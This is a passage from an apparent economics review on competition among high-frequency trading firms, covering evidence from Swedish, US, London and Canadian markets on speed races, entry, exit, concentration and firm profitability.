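| 2011 | 10 | 0.275 (3.6) | 0.225 (4.4) |
| 2012 | 13 | 0.306 (3.3) | 0.216 (4.6) |
| 2013 | 13 | 0.298 (3.4) | 0.186 (5.4) |
| 2014 | 11 | 0.344 (2.9) | 0.290 (3.4) |

Over the five years, the revenue index stayed between 0.275 and 0.354 and the volume index between 0.186 and 0.304. Neither shows the steady decline one might expect as new firms enter. Baron and colleagues interpret the lasting concentration as a sign that firms compete on relative speed.

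A daily revenue index, however, would be high even if all the firms were equally good. Suppose twelve equally large firms all have the median Sharpe ratio of 1.61. On any one day, chance typically shifts a firm's revenue by about ten times its expected revenue. Five or six firms therefore lose money, and the index leaves them out. The others divide the day's gains unevenly because some were luckier. If daily results are independent and normally distributed, the index averages about 0.25, the same as for four firms with equal revenue. With eight firms, it averages about 0.37, slightly above the value measured when about eight firms were active.

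Luck could therefore explain much of the measured concentration of revenue, though not all of it, since the best firms had far steadier revenue than this example assumes. But an index of 0.35 on a typical day doesn't mean that the same two or three firms earn most of the money every day.

Averages over the whole sample are a better guide, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. For *N* firms, the index equals (1 + (*s*/*m*)²)/*N*, where *m* is the mean revenue per firm and *s* is the standard deviation across firms. The 16 firms had a mean of 18,181 kronor a day and a standard deviation of 29,519, which gives an index of about 0.23, equivalent to between four and five equal firms. For trading volume, the index is 0.18, equivalent to about five and a half. Both figures are approximate, because the calculation treats firms that stayed for a few months the same as those that stayed for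 five years. They still suggest that concentration was real and that a small group of firms shared most of the business.

Luck affects the index by volume much less, since a firm's volume can't be negative and should vary less from day to day. By this measure, concentration fell until 2013 as more firms became active, then rose almost to its starting level. A straight line through these five years shows a slight decline, but hides the fall and the rise.

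### More firms, more trading and similar revenue

Combined revenue is a more direct test of the economic models than concentration is. In Sweden, it rose from 166,484 kronor a day in the first half of 2010 to 348,687 in the first half of 2014, then fell to 192,896 in the second half of that year. Baron and colleagues estimated a rise of 22,682 kronor a year, which is barely distinguishable from no change. Over the same period, the fastest firms became several times faster, and the number of active firms grew by about three.

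HFT firms also had to trade much more to earn this money. Their daily volume tripled, from 1.6 to 4.9 billion kronor, while revenue per million kronor traded fell from about 100 kronor to 44. Price competition should lower the margin, while a race should keep combined revenue stable. On balance, the Swedish figures fit the race model better, but they aren't adjusted for changes in volatility.

Investors gained little when new firms entered. HFT revenue as a share of other traders' volume rose from 0.13 basis points in early 2010 to 0.43 in early 2013, partly because that volume fell, and was 0.20 by late 2014. Even at its highest, this cost was small compared with the half-spread of 2 to 6 basis points that investors typically paid in these stocks.

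### Newcomers and exits

Baron and colleagues count entry and exit separately for each stock. A firm is a newcomer in a stock for its first three months of trading there, and it exits on the last day it appears in that stock. They ignore any gaps in between and don't count mergers as exits.

An established firm earned an average of 1,430 kronor per stock per day. Newcomers earned 1,900 kronor less in their first month and 3,050 less in their second, so they lost money in both. By the third month, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Newcomers' revenue per krona traded was never reliably lower, so the researchers infer that they struggle to win enough trades rather than choosing worse ones.

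Newcomers were also slower than established firms, by 44 milliseconds in the first month, 135 in the second and 23 in the third. Established firms had an average latency of about 15 milliseconds. A few very slow newcomers may account for these gaps, and some of them may never have intended to race. But the figures don't support the idea that newcomers failed because they were a few microseconds too late.

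It is less clear how often newcomers left, because the 2017 paper gives conflicting figures. According to the text, a newcomer's probability of exit was 1.4 percentage points a day higher in the first month. That increase alone would drive out about a quarter of newcomers over 21 trading days. But the results table gives probabilities in thousandths, with 0.53 for an established firm and an additional 1.455 for a newcomer, which would make the increase only about 0.15 percentage points a day.

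Established firms' daily chance of leaving a stock must be 0.53 in a thousand rather than 0.53 percent. With 16 firms and 25 stocks, there can be at most 400 exits, since each firm can leave each stock only once. The analysis covers 241,053 combinations of firm, stock and day, so a 0.53 percent chance would imply nearly 1,300 exits. A chance of 0.53 in a thousand implies about 130, which is possible.

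The table's figures lead to a much milder conclusion about newcomers:

| | Daily chance of leaving a stock | Chance of leaving within 21 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| Established firm | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Newcomer in its first month | 0.20% | 4.1% |

A newcomer was therefore nearly four times as likely to leave as an established firm, but 96 percent of newcomers stayed through the first month. The extra risk was about the same in the second month and gone by the third. There was early selection, but it was weaker than the paper's text suggests.

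Even this result probably rests on fewer independent events than it appears to. A firm that stops trading in Sweden can add up to 25 exits to the data, while one that drops only its least profitable stock adds one. If two or three slow firms tried the whole Swedish market and gave up within weeks, they alone could produce much of the pattern. Such firms may also have kept trading in other countries.

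### US index futures

Three of the four authors had already studied a much larger market, futures on the S&P 500 share index. About 3 million contracts changed hands a day, each worth about $50,000. All trading took place on one exchange, so no firm could move its orders to another venue unnoticed. For that study, Baron and colleagues used regulatory records from August 2010 to August 2012, omitting the four months a year in which contracts expire.

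The study classified a trader as an HFT firm if it traded more than 5,000 contracts on a typical day, ended the day with a position below 5 percent of its volume, and kept its position from varying by more than 10 percent of volume during the day, judged by the median across days. The 85 "firms" that qualified were actually trading accounts. Some companies had several, and the researchers understood that most trading desks operated fairly independently. The study therefore can't measure how much of the market a company controls, and it may record an exit when a company only moves its trading to another account.

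These accounts had a median Sharpe ratio of 4.3, compared with 1.61 for the firms in the Swedish study, and 10 percent of them had ratios above 12.7. The selection rule probably explains part of this difference. It excludes traders that hold large positions overnight, and those positions would make their daily revenue more variable. The Swedish study included firms that described themselves as fast traders, whatever they held overnight.

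The revenue was also much larger. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012), an earlier draft, reports that the accounts together gained over $23 million in August 2010, nearly three times what HFT firms earned from 25 Swedish stocks in a year. The 2014 version values each trade one minute later, and by that measure the accounts gained about $35 million from other traders in the same month. The figures differ presumably because some of the gains disappeared after the first minute.

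Speed and trading style both mattered. Baron and colleagues call an account aggressive if incoming orders made up more than 60 percent of its volume, passive if less than 20 percent, and mixed otherwise.

| Type of account | Number | Average daily revenue per account |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 18 | $74,000 |
| Mixed | 39 | $27,910 |
| Passive | 28 | $12,600 |

By the one-minute measure, aggressive accounts made about 44 percent of their gains from the other two types of HFT account. So an HFT firm has to protect its quotes from other HFT firms as well as earn the spread from investors. Accounts that ranked higher in speed tended to earn more revenue in all three types, and the link was strongest for aggressive accounts. In Sweden, by contrast, aggressive trading had no reliable link to revenue after controlling for speed and position size.

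Persistence was similar to the Swedish result. The month-to-month coefficient for returns was 0.72 for both aggressive and passive accounts, and 0.41 for mixed ones. Revenue per account did not generally decline over the two years, even after controlling for volatility and other traders' volume. The Swedish trends did not control for either, so this result is useful support for the race model.

Passive trading in this contract became more concentrated, whereas concentration in Sweden ended roughly where it began. Among passive accounts, the daily concentration index by revenue rose from 0.287 in 2010 to 0.545 in the second half of 2012, though that half consists of only July and August. The rise is equivalent to a fall from 3.5 equal accounts to 1.8. The index by volume, where luck matters less, also rose among passive accounts, from 0.129 to 0.331, or from nearly eight equal accounts to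 three. Among aggressive accounts, the index by revenue was 0.362 in 2010 and 0.381 in late 2011, with no clear trend.

Established aggressive accounts returned an average of 0.67 percent a day. New ones lost 0.08 percent a day in their first month, barely broke even in the second, and returned 0.41 percent a day in the third. Their daily probability of exit was also 1.86 percentage points higher in the first month, which alone would remove about a third of them in 21 trading days. New passive accounts had no such disadvantage in returns or survival.

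Selection looks much harsher here than in Sweden, but the estimate must rest on very few accounts. Of the 18 aggressive accounts in the study, 14 were already active in August 2010, so perhaps four were newcomers, and one or two departures may account for the whole estimate. The contrast between aggressive and passive newcomers is more interesting than the exact rate, because it suggests that a new firm's chances depend on how it tries to enter.

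### The losers of races in London

Neither study could observe a race directly. When two firms try to take the same stale quote, market data record the winner's trade but not the loser's order, because nothing is left for that order to trade with. The data also omit a market maker's request to cancel the quote if it arrives too late.

Aquilina and colleagues realized that the exchange's own computers keep a record of failed orders and cancellations, because the exchange sends the firm a message each time one fails. The UK regulator, where two of the three authors worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest UK stocks over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The exchange timestamped each message to the microsecond as it reached the outer edge of its system. If one firm trades against a quote and another firm's attempt fails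 almost immediately afterwards, the two were probably racing.

The average stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. About 22 percent of trading volume in these stocks took place in races. Counting attempts up to 3 milliseconds apart as races raised the share to 44 percent, though some of the firms in these longer races were probably not responding to the same signal.

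Winning a race was worth £2 on average, about half of the smallest possible price step. In 10 percent of races, winning was worth £7 or more. In about 20 percent, the price had moved against the winner one second later, so being first did not guarantee a profit. At £2 each, the races in the 100 largest stocks come to about £107,000 a day, or £27 million a year, on this one exchange. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage is worth around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

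In London, races cost investors 0.53 basis points of the volume traded outside them. That is more than HFT firms in Sweden earned from all their strategies, per krona of other traders' volume. The main reason may be that the Swedish figure is net, so one HFT firm's gain cancels another's loss, while the London figure includes whatever fast firms take from each other. The leading firms themselves had posted about 42 percent of the quotes taken in races. If one counts only what they took from the rest of the market, the London cost would be nearer 0.3 basis points, which is within the Swedish range.

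### Whether the winner takes all

The leading firms won most races and also lost most of them:

| | Share of all wins | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading firms | 55% | 66% |
| Six leading firms | 82% | 87% |

Although each race had only one winner, no firm came close to winning every race. The three leading firms won an average of about 18 percent of races each. If wins were spread as evenly as these figures allow, the Herfindahl index would be about 0.125, the same as for eight firms with equal shares. The true index could be considerably higher, because the leader may have won many more races than the next two.

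Firms of nearly equal speed normally lose races often. If three equally fast firms race 300 times, each can expect to win 100 races and lose 200. All three can be very profitable, because a lost race costs almost nothing if the order simply fails. A firm that never loses may be entering only the easiest races. The London results fit a market in which a few firms are fast enough to take part and share the prizes, and they contradict the idea that one firm is always first.

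"Winner-takes-all" accurately describes competition among HFT firms for a single opportunity, but is misleading as a description of the industry. The 2014 version of the US study uses the term because a few accounts earn far more than the median. In Sweden, too, the second to fifth fastest firms earned more than twice as much as slower ones. A firm apparently has to be in the leading group to survive but doesn't have to be first, though coming first brings more revenue.

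The six firms also differed in how they used their speed. Together they took about 80 percent of the volume traded in races and supplied the quotes for 42 percent of it. Four of them did most of the sniping, which suggests that the other two relied more on market making. Firms with different strategies may therefore all need speed.

Other market participants supplied the remaining 58 percent of the quotes taken in races but took only 20 percent, so on balance they lost these races to the leading firms. Besides slow HFT firms, this group probably includes banks and the programs that investors use to complete large orders. They did not necessarily lose money overall, since slow market makers can cover such losses from the spread.

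The London firms raced at speeds that are probably no longer exceptional. MacKenzie's interviewee described sub-microsecond responses a year later, so a lead of 5 to 10 microseconds may now be more than enough to win a race. Races cannot explain the size of today's largest trading firms. The estimate of $5 billion a year from latency arbitrage worldwide, extrapolated from 2015 data, is about one-eighth of the trading revenue that Jane Street alone reported for 2025. For races to account for revenue on that scale, latency arbitrage would have to have become several times more lucrative, and one firm would have to win most of it.

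## Natural experiments on entry and speed, and how firms divide the market

The fastest firms in the Swedish records earned the most, but this could happen even if speed earned nothing. A firm with very good engineers will probably have both fast computers and accurate forecasts, and its revenue may come from the forecasts. A rich firm can also afford more speed, so revenue may lead to speed rather than result from it. If speed itself earns money, a firm can buy its way into the leading group. But a mediocre firm will gain little from a faster cable if speed is only a by-product of good engineering, because competition then favors good engineers.

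Natural experiments can help separate these explanations. The researcher looks for an outside event that changed some firms' speed or the number of rivals they faced, then compares the performance of those firms with that of unaffected firms before and after the event. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a volatile month, cancels out.

### Two faster connections in Stockholm

The Stockholm exchange began selling an optional, faster colocation service on March 14, 2011, and an even faster one, also optional, on September 17, 2012. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015) studied the second upgrade in *Trading Fast and Slow*. They found, as Baron and colleagues report, that only about half of the affected exchange members took it immediately, so some HFT firms overtook others in speed.

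Baron and colleagues compared each firm's results in the last full month before an upgrade with its results in the second full month after it. They skipped a month because firms seemed to need time to make use of the new connection. After the first upgrade, two firms rose in the speed ranking and three fell, and after the second, one rose and one fell. The table shows the average for each group.

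| Measure | Three firms that gained rank | Four firms that lost rank | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue (kronor) | 9,537 → 52,770 | 31,557 → 32,811 | 41,978 |
| Daily volume (million kronor) | 416 → 537 | 449 → 398 | 172 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.47 → 1.68 | 5.50 → 4.70 | 1.01 |

The firms that gained rank earned far more afterwards, while the others earned about the same as before. Revenue per krona traded rose in both groups, and chance could explain the difference between the two increases. This supports the earlier finding that speed mainly helps a firm win more trades. The results were similar for periods of 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks before and after the upgrades.

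Part of the improvement may be a recovery from a bad month. The firms that gained rank started out earning about 22,000 kronor a day less than the others, and firms with unusually low revenue tend to move back toward the average. But these firms moved well ahead of the others, whereas recovery alone would be expected at most to close the gap, or about half of the 41,978 kronor.

Seven firms are too few to prove much. Suppose the upgrades had no effect on revenue and the firms fell into their groups by chance. There are ten ways to choose two winners from the five firms that changed rank in 2011, and two ways to choose one from the two firms in 2012, which makes 20 combinations. Even the combination most favorable to speed would come up by chance one time in 20. Baron and colleagues report much stronger statistical significance for revenue, but their test assumes that changes in revenue are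 normally distributed, which seven observations are too few to check. They describe the evidence as suggestive.

Firms chose whether to buy the upgrades, although the exchange set the dates. A firm about to expand in Sweden had a good reason to buy the faster connection, and its revenue might have risen anyway. The researchers also left out firms whose rank stayed the same, including some that became faster in absolute terms. Including those faster firms could have tested the race model more directly, because it predicts that they would gain nothing.

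The firms that fell behind traded less but earned slightly more, which does not fit the race model. If firms compete for a fixed prize, those firms should have lost revenue. The winners may have taken their extra revenue from investors or from HFT firms whose rank did not change, or market conditions may have raised revenue for everyone.

### The first high-frequency traders on a new exchange

Other studies examine what happens when a new HFT firm arrives. Albert Menkveld (2013) followed one such firm on Chi-X, a trading venue that in 2007 was beginning to compete with Europe's national exchanges. *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets, 2014) reports that spreads on Chi-X fell by 50 percent when the firm started trading there. A new exchange needs someone to post prices before investors will use it, so one market maker can make a large difference. But a study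 of a single entrant provides little evidence about how HFT firms respond to each other.

Alpha, a Canadian exchange, opened in November 2008. It soon had the second-largest share of Canadian trading, behind the Toronto Stock Exchange, and by January 2010 it had about a fifth. *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019), the later version of the same study, followed 279 stocks on Alpha until September 2012. It found no HFT firms in the first five months and then 11 that arrived one after another.

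A firm's entry date in a stock was the first day it traded at least 1,000 shares of that stock on Alpha. The researchers compared trading in the stock before and after that date with trading in similar Alpha stocks. This comparison requires that the entry date not depend on temporary conditions, since a firm that always entered just as spreads were about to narrow would seem to have caused the narrowing. Spreads, volatility and trading volume in the days, weeks and months before entry did not predict when a firm would enter.

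Spreads on Alpha narrowed when a second HFT firm began trading a stock, and again when a third did, but matched Toronto's only after a fourth did. Investors' trading costs fell after the entry of firms that mainly posted resting orders, and kept falling over the next three months. Firms that mainly sent incoming orders had little effect on these costs, and the researchers found no identifiable harm.

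The 2014 version gives more detail on the incumbents, the HFT firms already trading a stock. It covers 240 entries by 17 firms and compares the ten trading days before each entry with the ten days after. On average, a newcomer raised the combined HFT share of trading by 2.6 percentage points and reduced the incumbents' share by 2.9. The first entrants in a stock raised the combined share by 6.2 points. From the third entrant on, HFT firms already had more than 40 percent of the trading. Any increase was then too small to distinguish from chance, and entrants mostly took business from other HFT firms.

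Incumbents also offered better prices after the entry of a firm that mainly posted resting orders. Their narrowest spread fell by about 0.8 basis points, from about 4.5. The newcomers' own spreads averaged 5.6 basis points, so they did not usually undercut the incumbents. Incumbents apparently narrowed their spreads just because the newcomers were there to compete for the next trade. When newcomers mainly sent incoming orders, prices moved less in the incumbents' favor after the incumbents traded, presumably because the newcomers were using some of the same information.

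The estimates of revenue are much less reliable. They suggest that incumbents earned $27 less per $10,000 traded after an entry, but this figure is not distinguishable from zero. It is also implausibly large, since a firm that earned a full spread of 4.5 basis points on every trade would make only $4.50 per $10,000. The data omit other exchanges, so a firm that bought on Alpha and sold in Toronto would appear to end the day with a large position. Changes in the value of such positions could be much larger than what the firm earned from trading.

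### Why several entrants might matter

If market makers simply undercut each other on price, two equally good firms should remove most of the profit, and a third or fourth would change little. In the race model, the spread does not depend on the number of firms. Brogaard and Garriott think Alpha better fits a third kind of model, in which each firm decides how much to trade and the spread adjusts to the total.

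Suppose investors trade 120,000 shares a day if the spread is zero, and 10,000 fewer for every cent of spread. HFT firms have no costs and earn the spread on each share. Each firm chooses the volume that earns it the most, given the volumes the others choose.

| HFT firms | Spread (cents) | Shares traded by each firm | Total shares traded | Combined daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 60,000 | 60,000 | $3,600 |
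| 2 | 4.0 | 40,000 | 80,000 | $3,200 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 30,000 | 90,000 | $2,700 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 24,000 | 96,000 | $2,304 |

Brogaard and Garriott found that each new firm on Alpha increased total trading, took business from the incumbents and narrowed the spread, and that the early entrants had the largest effects. They could not rule out price competition because they had no data on the firms' costs.

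In this model, unlike the race model, combined revenue falls with every entrant. The Swedish records show no such fall between 2010 and 2014. Jonathan Brogaard worked on both studies, and the 2019 Alpha paper suggests a way to reconcile their results. Entry reduced revenue on a new exchange with few HFT firms, but once the exchange matured, competition on relative speed might still keep profits higher than ordinary competition would allow.

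### A second firm in Stockholm

Breckenfelder (2019), in *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*, reached the opposite conclusion about spreads. He studied the 30 stocks in Stockholm's main share index from June 2009 to January 2010, when international HFT firms had only recently begun trading there. On some days only one of these firms traded a given stock, and on others two or more did. He compared trading in the days around 228 changes between the two.

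With two or more HFT firms, the spread was about 5 percent wider and a trade of a given size moved the price 23 percent further. Intraday volatility was 9 to 14 percent higher, depending on the measure, but day-to-day volatility did not change. The share of other traders' incoming volume in orders that the exchange could not fill completely also rose, from about 32 to 36 percent.

Breckenfelder attributes this to a change in how the firms traded. He calls a trade speculative if it follows the direction of the price over the previous five minutes and the price then reverses over the next five. Such trades rose from 29 to 41 percent of HFT volume when firms competed. Competing firms also traded in the same direction in about 70 percent of five-minute periods. They were more often adding to temporary price movements instead of absorbing them.

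News, rather than competition, might explain these results. If a company announces poor earnings, its share price becomes more volatile that day, and a second HFT firm may start trading the stock to profit from the volatility. Breckenfelder found no unusual trend in the days before a firm entered, but this does not rule out news that arrived on the same day.

His second test largely avoids this problem. On October 26, 2009, the exchange reduced the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change, for most of these stocks. Whether a stock's tick size changed depended on its price, which has little to do with how the stock trades. In the stocks whose ticks became smallest relative to their prices, HFT firms' share of trading tripled to about 24 percent, and more firms competed. In a second group of affected stocks, their share doubled to about 16 percent, but competition did not increase.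 HFT activity did not change in the remaining stocks, which kept their old tick size.

More HFT without more competition left trading conditions unchanged or improved them. Where more firms competed, trades moved the price about 21 percent further and five-minute volatility was about 15 percent higher, after allowing for the general effect of the reform. This is stronger evidence than the daily comparisons. But the stocks that attracted new firms also had the smallest ticks relative to their prices, and very small ticks may make trades move prices further by spreading orders over more price levels.

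Breckenfelder (2020), in *How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?*, describes two opposing effects of entry. It brings more trading, which makes shares easier to buy and sell, but also more speculation, which makes them harder to trade. The final version, published in a journal in 2024, reaches the same overall conclusion, though the data are old.

### Why the two studies disagree

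The conflict is sharpest over the second HFT firm to trade a stock. Its arrival narrowed spreads on Alpha and widened them in Stockholm.

| | Alpha (2019 version) | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2008 to September 2012 | June 2009 to January 2010 |
| Trading covered | One new exchange with a minority of Canadian trading | Nearly all continuous trading in the stocks |
| How the researcher identified HFT firms | By their trading behavior | By name |
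| What counts as entry | A firm starts trading a stock on Alpha and continues for three months | The number of active firms rises from one to two or more |
| Period compared | Three months | Up to three days before and after |

Breckenfelder makes three objections to the Alpha data. The first is that Brogaard and Garriott had to guess which traders were HFT firms. Their count did fall from 17 in the 2014 version of their paper to 11 in the 2019 version, although they also changed their criteria and the set of stocks. The second is that most trading in these stocks took place elsewhere. A firm new to Alpha might have traded the same stock in Toronto for years, so its arrival need not have increased the number of competitors. The third is that Alpha was growing quickly and installing faster servers, which could have narrowed spreads by itself. This objection is weaker, because Brogaard and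 Garriott compared Alpha stocks with other Alpha stocks that had the same servers.

Breckenfelder's data have a different weakness. Over eight months, the average stock in his sample of 30 switched between having one active HFT firm and having several about once a month, and another switch often followed within three days. Many entrants therefore left within days, and incumbents had little time to adjust. On Alpha, by contrast, the benefits of entry grew over three months.

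The two results may both be right. Alpha began with wide spreads and few firms willing to post prices, so each new market maker added quotes that the market lacked. Stockholm was an established exchange with plenty of other traders, where a second HFT firm may have mainly added competition for the same short-lived price movements. If so, the effect of entry depends on how much liquidity other traders already provide. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

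Alpha's later history is consistent with this. In 2015 the exchange introduced a speed bump to discourage fast trading. According to Breckenfelder, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found that HFT firms' share of trading on Alpha fell and trading conditions improved. Alpha had benefited from attracting HFT firms in 2009, but six years later it could apparently benefit from discouraging some of them.

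Both entry studies show that HFT firms adapt within days or weeks when a rival arrives. They provide much less evidence of selection. The incumbents in Brogaard and Garriott's study lost business, but the study does not report whether any later left, and it excludes newcomers that gave up within three months. Breckenfelder's exits include cases where a firm stopped trading a stock for only a few days.

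### Three strategies in Canada

An industry can have many firms and still be uncompetitive if each does something different. *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms* (Boehmer, Li and Saar, 2017) measured how much HFT firms' strategies overlapped. It used records from Canada's market regulator that named each trader and covered all five main trading venues. The researchers identified 31 HFT firms from websites, press reports and trading data, and followed them in 52 large stocks on 30 days between June 2010 and March 2011. Ten of the days were among the market's best, ten were among its worst, and ten were nearly flat. Together the firms accounted for 46 percent of trading volume.

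The researchers couldn't see the firms' programs, so they counted the messages each firm sent about each stock in every second of trading. Suppose a jump in index futures makes firms A and B send 50 messages each, while C and D send almost none. A large order in Toronto then prompts a burst of messages from C and D but not from A and B. If this pattern repeats, A and B are probably following one strategy and C and D another.

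Principal component analysis is a statistical method that can find such groups automatically in data too large to sort by eye, here 31 firms and 36.5 million combinations of stock and second. It first finds the weighted combination of the firms' message counts that accounts for as much of their variation as possible, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Boehmer and colleagues placed a firm in a group if its activity had a correlation of at least 0.35 with one of these combinations.

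They found three patterns that several firms shared and inferred the strategy behind each from the market conditions in which it was most active. The last column gives the average correlation between pairs of firms in the group, measured across stocks in each second.

| Likely strategy | Firms | Firms also in another group | Average correlation between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage between exchanges | 8 | 4 | 0.320 |
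| Market making | 6 | 2 | 0.325 |
| Short-term bets on price direction | 4 | 2 | 0.196 |

The arbitrage firms were busiest when firms sent messages to several exchanges at once and spreads differed between exchanges. The market makers were busiest when HFT firms were using resting orders to trade and many shares were on offer. The third group was busiest when prices were volatile and few shares were available near the current price. Boehmer and colleagues stress that the group names are only their interpretation.

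Arbitrage had the most firms, but market making was about as crowded when measured by how closely the firms' activity matched. Betting on price direction was less crowded by both measures. The 14 firms in these groups sent 96 percent of all HFT messages and did 79 percent of HFT trading. The method could not match the other 17 firms to any group.

The three patterns together explain only about 20 percent of the variation in the firms' activity, so even firms in the same group did many things differently. With this method, differences in speed may also look like differences in strategy. If two firms respond to the same signal but one takes a few seconds longer, their messages fall in different seconds.

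Prices in these markets moved less from second to second when market-making firms competed more closely, as measured by how alike they acted. This held even after Boehmer and colleagues controlled for how active each group was. The result agrees better with the Alpha study than with Breckenfelder's. Breckenfelder objects that similarity between firms cannot separate competition from the overall growth of HFT. The controls reduce this problem, but Boehmer and colleagues had no outside event that changed the number of competitors. They also warn that the result may not hold during a crash.

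### Whether specialization shelters slower firms

The 17 firms outside the three groups are natural candidates for sheltered specialists. They sent about 4 percent of HFT messages but did 21 percent of HFT trading, so as a group they traded nearly seven times as much per message as the other 14. They probably relied less on posting quotes, since a market maker has to revise its quotes constantly. But the study does not compare their speed with the other firms' speed, and some may have been beginners or had unsuccessful strategies.

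On Alpha, firms that arrived later traded differently. According to the 2014 version, incoming orders made up 38 percent of the first entrants' trades in a stock, but 88 percent of the trades of the sixth and later entrants. Perhaps existing market makers had left little room for more. But any niche the later firms found was not very protected, because they still took trading volume from the incumbents.

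The Swedish records allow a more direct test of the theory that slower firms earn money by holding shares for longer and accepting more risk. Baron and colleagues found no evidence for this. Firms with larger positions relative to their volume earned less, and firms that held shares for longer had lower Sharpe ratios. But some firms may have offset their risk with futures, which the records omit, and the sample mostly excludes banks and other patient traders that specialize in holding risk.

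After the colocation upgrades, the four firms that fell in the speed ranking still did well, with an average Sharpe ratio of 4.70, compared with 1.68 for the three that rose. The firms that fell must have had some advantage besides rank, such as skill, experience or a different strategy, but four firms observed for a few months provide little evidence of which.

A better test would follow slow firms for several years and check whether those with unusual strategies keep trading longer than those with crowded ones. The Canadian records identify the strategies but cover only 30 days. The Swedish records cover five years, but Baron and colleagues did not group the firms by strategy, and with 16 firms each group would be very small.

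## Company accounts and industry history: growth, mergers and closures

A firm that disappears from the Stockholm or Toronto records may have closed or moved its computers to a busier market. We can tell which only from the history of the companies, including their mergers, closures and the survivors' earnings.

### The fall after 2009

Rosenblatt Securities estimated that HFT firms made a profit of about $4.9 billion from US shares in 2009 and at most $1.25 billion in 2012. The research firm Tabb Group estimated their revenue from US shares at $7.2 billion in 2009 and expected it to be less than $1 billion in 2017. Few HFT firms published accounts, so both companies had to estimate from outside, but the three-quarters fall in Rosenblatt's figures over three years is too large to be explained by rough methods.

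Price competition could produce such a fall, and so could calmer markets. The VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in US shares, averaged about 31 in 2009, just after the financial crisis, and about 18 in 2012. In the race model's worked example, a drop of that size cuts combined revenue by roughly 40 percent if price jumps become smaller and by roughly 65 percent if they become rarer. Calmer markets alone could therefore explain much of the decline, though probably not all.

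The Swedish and US futures records both begin in 2010. Baron and colleagues found that HFT revenue did not decline as new firms entered, but their measurements began after the industry's best year in US shares. A series starting in 2009 might have looked quite different.

### Mergers and sales

Getco, founded in 1999, was one of the largest HFT firms in US shares at the industry's peak. Its profit fell by about 90 percent in 2012. Knight, founded in 1995, traded mainly with the customers of retail brokers. After Knight's software failure in August 2012, Getco and several other investors provided the money that kept it in business, and in July 2013 the two firms merged to form KCG. Virtu, founded in 2008, bought KCG in 2017 for about $1.4 billion. In 2019 Virtu paid about $1 billion for ITG, a broker that carries out large orders for investment funds.

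Two large HFT firms disappeared through these deals, Knight because of one catastrophic mistake and Getco because its business had been shrinking. Getco's offer valued Knight alone at about $1.4 billion, as much as Virtu later paid for KCG, the company formed by merging the two. These prices are hard to interpret because KCG had sold businesses and bought back its own shares in the meantime.

Virtu was already fast when it bought KCG. The purchase gave it a large business with retail brokers, which send their customers' orders straight to a market maker rather than to an exchange. A market maker wins these orders by giving brokers good prices and reliable service, so being first at the exchange matters less.

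Several smaller firms also sold their businesses to other trading firms. The Chicago firm DRW bought Chopper Trading in 2015 and RGM Advisors in 2017. Quantlab bought the high-frequency business of Teza Technologies in 2017, and Hudson River Trading bought Sun Trading in 2018. Teza left HFT but stayed in business, managing other people's money.

Most of these sales came six to nine years after the peak. The firms stayed long after revenue had quickly collapsed, presumably because they had savings or owners willing to wait for a better year. One would expect such a delay from Dutta and Radner's model of firms that run down their capital. Because of the delay, survival to 2013 was weak evidence that a firm could last in the new conditions.

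### What speed costs

Baron and colleagues collected the public accounts of five HFT firms: Virtu for 2011 to 2015, Getco for 2009 to 2012, its successor KCG for 2013 to 2015, the Amsterdam firm Flow Traders for 2012 to 2015, and Jump Trading for 2010. Because KCG contained Getco, these were four businesses, and Virtu's later purchase of KCG reduced them to three. Profits ranged from 27.4 to 64.5 percent of trading revenue. Fixed costs, which do not rise with trading volume, made up only 15 to 30 percent of total costs.

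These ranges imply that fixed costs took up between 5 and 22 percent of revenue. In the race model with ten identical firms, spending on speed takes up all revenue. Real firms kept far more of their revenue than we would expect if equally good rivals could enter freely.

Suppose a firm has trading revenue of $100 million, fixed costs of $10 million, and other costs of 40 cents per dollar of revenue. A smaller rival with the same fixed costs and the same other costs per dollar would break even at a revenue of about $17 million. If $10 million a year were enough to match the leader's speed, a firm one-sixth of its size could afford it. The price of equipment alone therefore seems too low to keep rivals out.

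Speed could still be a barrier in other ways. A firm's annual accounts show what it spends to stay fast, but not what it spent in earlier years learning how. People with that knowledge are also expensive, and their bonuses may count as a variable cost because they rise with profits. Figures for the market-making firm Citadel Securities suggest how large that cost can be. According to *Citadel Securities nets record US$12 billion trading haul* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, the firm had trading revenue of $12.2 billion in 2025 and a profit of about $5.4 billion. It spent $3.5 billion on pay in the first eleven months, more than half of the difference between the year's revenue and profit.

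The need to spread fixed costs over many markets also makes entry harder. The $10 million in the example is more than all the HFT firms in the Swedish study together earned in a year from the 25 stocks. An entrant that wants to compete on speed must therefore either trade in many markets from the start or lose money until it does.

The sample makes fixed costs look like a smaller share of total costs than they are for a typical firm. Virtu and Flow Traders published accounts because they were successful enough to sell shares to the public, and Getco did because it merged with Knight. In the example, fixed costs are 20 percent of the large firm's total costs but 60 percent of the break-even rival's. Firms that failed may have spent most of their money on equipment and data, but their accounts are missing from the sample.

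Margins also depend on how they are measured. NewsBreak's *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports a 62 percent margin for Virtu in the third quarter of 2026, calculated as adjusted profit before interest, taxes and depreciation, divided by trading income after exchange fees and similar costs. Because this measure excludes depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out, it omits part of what Virtu spends on speed. For the previous quarter, Finance Magnates' *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (2026) reports a net profit of 23.9 percent of total revenue, down from 29.3 percent a year earlier, after operating expenses rose by almost 30 percent.

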